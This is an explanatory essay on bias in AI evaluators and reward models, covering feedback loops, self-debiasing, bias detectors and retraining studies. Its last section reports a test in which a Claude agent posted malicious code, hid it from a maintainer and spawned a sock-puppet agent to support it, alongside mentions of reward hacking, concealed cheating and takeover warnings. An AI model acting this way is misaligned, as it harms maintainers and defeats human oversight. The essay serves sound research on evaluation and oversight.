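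### How the next evaluator could learn it

The habit can reach the next evaluator in two ways. Developers may train that evaluator on the current one's verdicts. They may also train a new model on the policy's answers and then use it as an evaluator. If nearly all the good answers in its training data open with concern, it may judge an answer without that opening to be poor.

A simple model shows when this loop would strengthen the bias. Let bₜ be the weight that the evaluator of generation t gives to a conscientious tone, and let g be the factor by which the bias changes when one evaluator learns from another. If a share h of the labels comes from outside the loop and those labels have a weight of b_out, then roughly

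bₜ₊₁ = (1 − h) × g × bₜ + h × b_out

The table starts from a weight of 0.20. All the values are invented.

| g | Share of outside labels | Weight in the outside labels | Weight after 5 generations | Weight in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | – | 0.50 | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | – | 0.07 | 0 |

Outside labels stop the runaway growth, but if the people who write them have the same slight preference, the evaluator still ends up with a bias two and a half times as strong as theirs. In practice, the growth would probably slow by itself, because training can't select for a tone that every answer already has. But the evaluator could keep the preference and mark down plain answers from other models.

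In WorldPM, larger preference models more closely matched the voters' preference for long answers, which suggests that g is above 1 for weak evaluators and close to 1 for strong ones. At g = 1, the feedback loop would leave the bias unchanged. But people labeled the data in WorldPM, so g could be different when an evaluator learns from another AI system.

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also tested part of the loop. They trained judges on reasoning from one of three teacher models, using 100 examples for each bias, and then gave each judge the same reinforcement learning. The final bias sensitivity rate was 10.8% with GPT-4o as the teacher, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. So a small amount of another model's reasoning may affect how biased the next judge is, although repeated runs with the same teacher might also differ by a few points. The experiment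 does not show that the judges acquired their teachers' biases.

Training a model on its own verdicts went wrong in both *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' study. But neither tracked a bias through several generations of separate evaluators and policies, which is the process the equation describes.

There is also some reassuring evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is not noticeably easier on verdicts that it believes are its own. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked it to review a verdict that they described either as its own or as another model's. The description changed accuracy after the review by at most 0.8 percentage points. But this does not rule out a preference shared by the judge and the reviewer, which could lead the reviewer to approve the same verdicts whoever it thought had given them.

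### What each argument recommends

If evaluators become more discerning as they become more capable, developers should use the strongest one available and give it enough time to reason and the tools to check claims. In the warfarin case, a stronger evaluator would know about the bleeding risk and notice that it wasn't mentioned.

If evaluators inherit the bias, developers should change the labels and what the evaluator is told to assess. They could use expert labels, checkable answers or the counterfactual training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. An evaluator given the principle "Which response shows more care for the patient?" may judge tone. Asking "Which response would better help the patient avoid harm?" directs its attention to the missing warning.

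If exploitation is the main problem, developers should limit how far they optimise the policy and keep some checks that never influence its training.

These recommendations compete for the same resources, since developers could use the strongest evaluator for the training signal or reserve it for independent checks. Suppose it misses 2% of the kinds of bad response a policy might produce, a weaker evaluator misses 5%, and their errors are independent. Together they then miss only the 0.1% that both overlook, whichever one developers use for training. This favours training with the stronger evaluator, since it gives the better signal and the weaker one can still catch 95% of the kinds the stronger one misses.

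But if the two evaluators make similar mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.36 (the figure Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families), both would overlook about 1.2%. The weaker evaluator would catch only about 40% of the kinds that the stronger one misses. Using the newest model to train the policy and an older model from the same company to check it could therefore give much less protection than their separate error rates suggest.

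Developers must similarly choose whether to use human labels to correct the evaluator or to test it. Labels used for correction no longer provide an independent test, and experts can label only so many answers.

Limiting optimisation can also sacrifice real progress if the evaluator is good. An independent check can show whether quality is still rising, so developers have reason to keep such checks even if they expect more capable evaluators to judge substance over style.

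### What the remedies achieve

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues tested two remedies for bias in three AI judges. The first adds a warning about a particular bias to the prompt. The second, self-debiasing, has the judge check its own verdict for that bias and then decide again. Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, by up to 15 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when the wrong answer came with fabricated citations and academic jargon.

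| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Self-debiasing | Warning in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 65.6 | 74.8 |

Opus was right 99% of the time on questions from the same collection when the wrong answers merely sounded confident. So it probably knew most of the facts, and the fabricated evidence misled it. This need not conflict with Lukassen and colleagues' finding that judges mark down invented citations, because some of those citations were absurd, while the fabricated evidence here seemed to support the false claim.

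The warning corrected 62 of Opus's 106 wrong verdicts, and self-debiasing corrected 28. When Opus reviewed a verdict, it often identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased. The warning was less reliable for other biases, and it slightly reduced the scores in 7 of the 21 combinations.

These remedies are less effective when nobody can name the bias. Asking Opus to look for "any systematic bias" raised its accuracy on fabricated citations by only 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 when the request named the bias. For long wrong answers, the gains were 0.8 and 4.6 points. The general request did work well against bias from the order of the answers.

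A larger problem is that six of the seven tests always put the attractive cue on the wrong answer, so they cannot detect over-correction. Yin and colleagues still conclude that self-debiasing does not over-correct, because it did not turn correct verdicts into wrong ones.

Another remedy adds a separate model to detect bias in each verdict. Yang, Bao and colleagues, in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained such detectors in 2025, and an 8-billion-parameter version raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 18.5%. They also showed that a detector can learn to rely on answer length. They trained one version to label verdicts as biased or unbiased, without any reasoning, on data in which the shorter answer was correct. Its accuracy fell to zero when the longer answer was always correct, while the version trained to reason stayed accurate. Yet when Yin and colleagues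 tried the reasoning version on newer judges, it made results worse in 5 of 9 cases with biases it had not been trained on. It also made all three judges less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though it had been trained on order bias.

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues reduced bias by retraining the judge. They had GPT-4o write poor answers with appealing style cues, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reject them. The LLM judge's bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Training without these answers reduced it to 20.7%, so the answers accounted for more than half of the fall. A preference model's rate was 12.2% with their method and 33.3% with ordinary training.

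The improved judges may have over-corrected. Before training, the LLM judge was right on 71.8% of ordinary pairs and 61.4% of pairs with an added cue. Afterwards it was right on 72.1% of ordinary pairs and 77.4% of pairs with a cue. It now did better with the cues than without them, which suggests that it had learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer.

Adding more of this training data did not help further. With as many added pairs as original ones, the LLM judge's bias sensitivity rate was 11.9%, and its agreement with the labels on RMB, a general test of judges, fell from 61.6% to 53.2%. Zhou and colleagues also applied the method to models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger LLM judges were less sensitive to the cues, but the preference models' sensitivity hardly changed with size. Neither this study nor Yin and colleagues' trained a policy against the improved judges, so the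 gains may not hold under optimisation.

Rubrics, panels and human audits all have limits. In the warfarin case, a rubric that requires a warning about bleeding would deny full marks to an answer that expresses concern but omits the warning, while an item such as "shows concern for the patient" would reward that answer. In *FrontierFinance*, a detailed rubric brought the judge much closer to the experts, but Liu and colleagues' policies exploited a judge despite rubrics. Panels help little when all the members favor the same tone. A pharmacist who read the answers would notice the missing warning at once, but experts can read only a small sample.

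### How far researchers trust AI feedback

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), he reasoned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton similarly said that producing answers people like is not the same as pursuing the goals they intended.

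Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task, then tried to hide what it had done from the project's maintainer. It also created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and supported the request, a more elaborate version of the claimed majority in CALM's tests. The example shows that a capable model can fake the signs of trustworthiness that a reviewer relies on, but it doesn't show that AI feedback taught the model to do so.

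Christiano thinks that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will be useful for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under control.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Anthropic similarly warned, when announcing its constitution, that training methods that work now might fail as models become more capable.

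*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that reflects better training signals, it counts against the view that models will inevitably game those signals. The lower measured rate could also mean that some cheating has become harder to detect.

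The most optimistic researchers expect AI systems to improve training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is strong evidence that automated research can reduce a failure once somebody can measure it.

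Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks could already score. They cite a warning that automated research may be dangerous where nobody can reliably check the results, because flawed human judgement would let mistakes through. Patel says Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a way to control superintelligence while AI progress is accelerating rapidly. A human or AI evaluator would then have to tell a sound solution from one that only looked sound.
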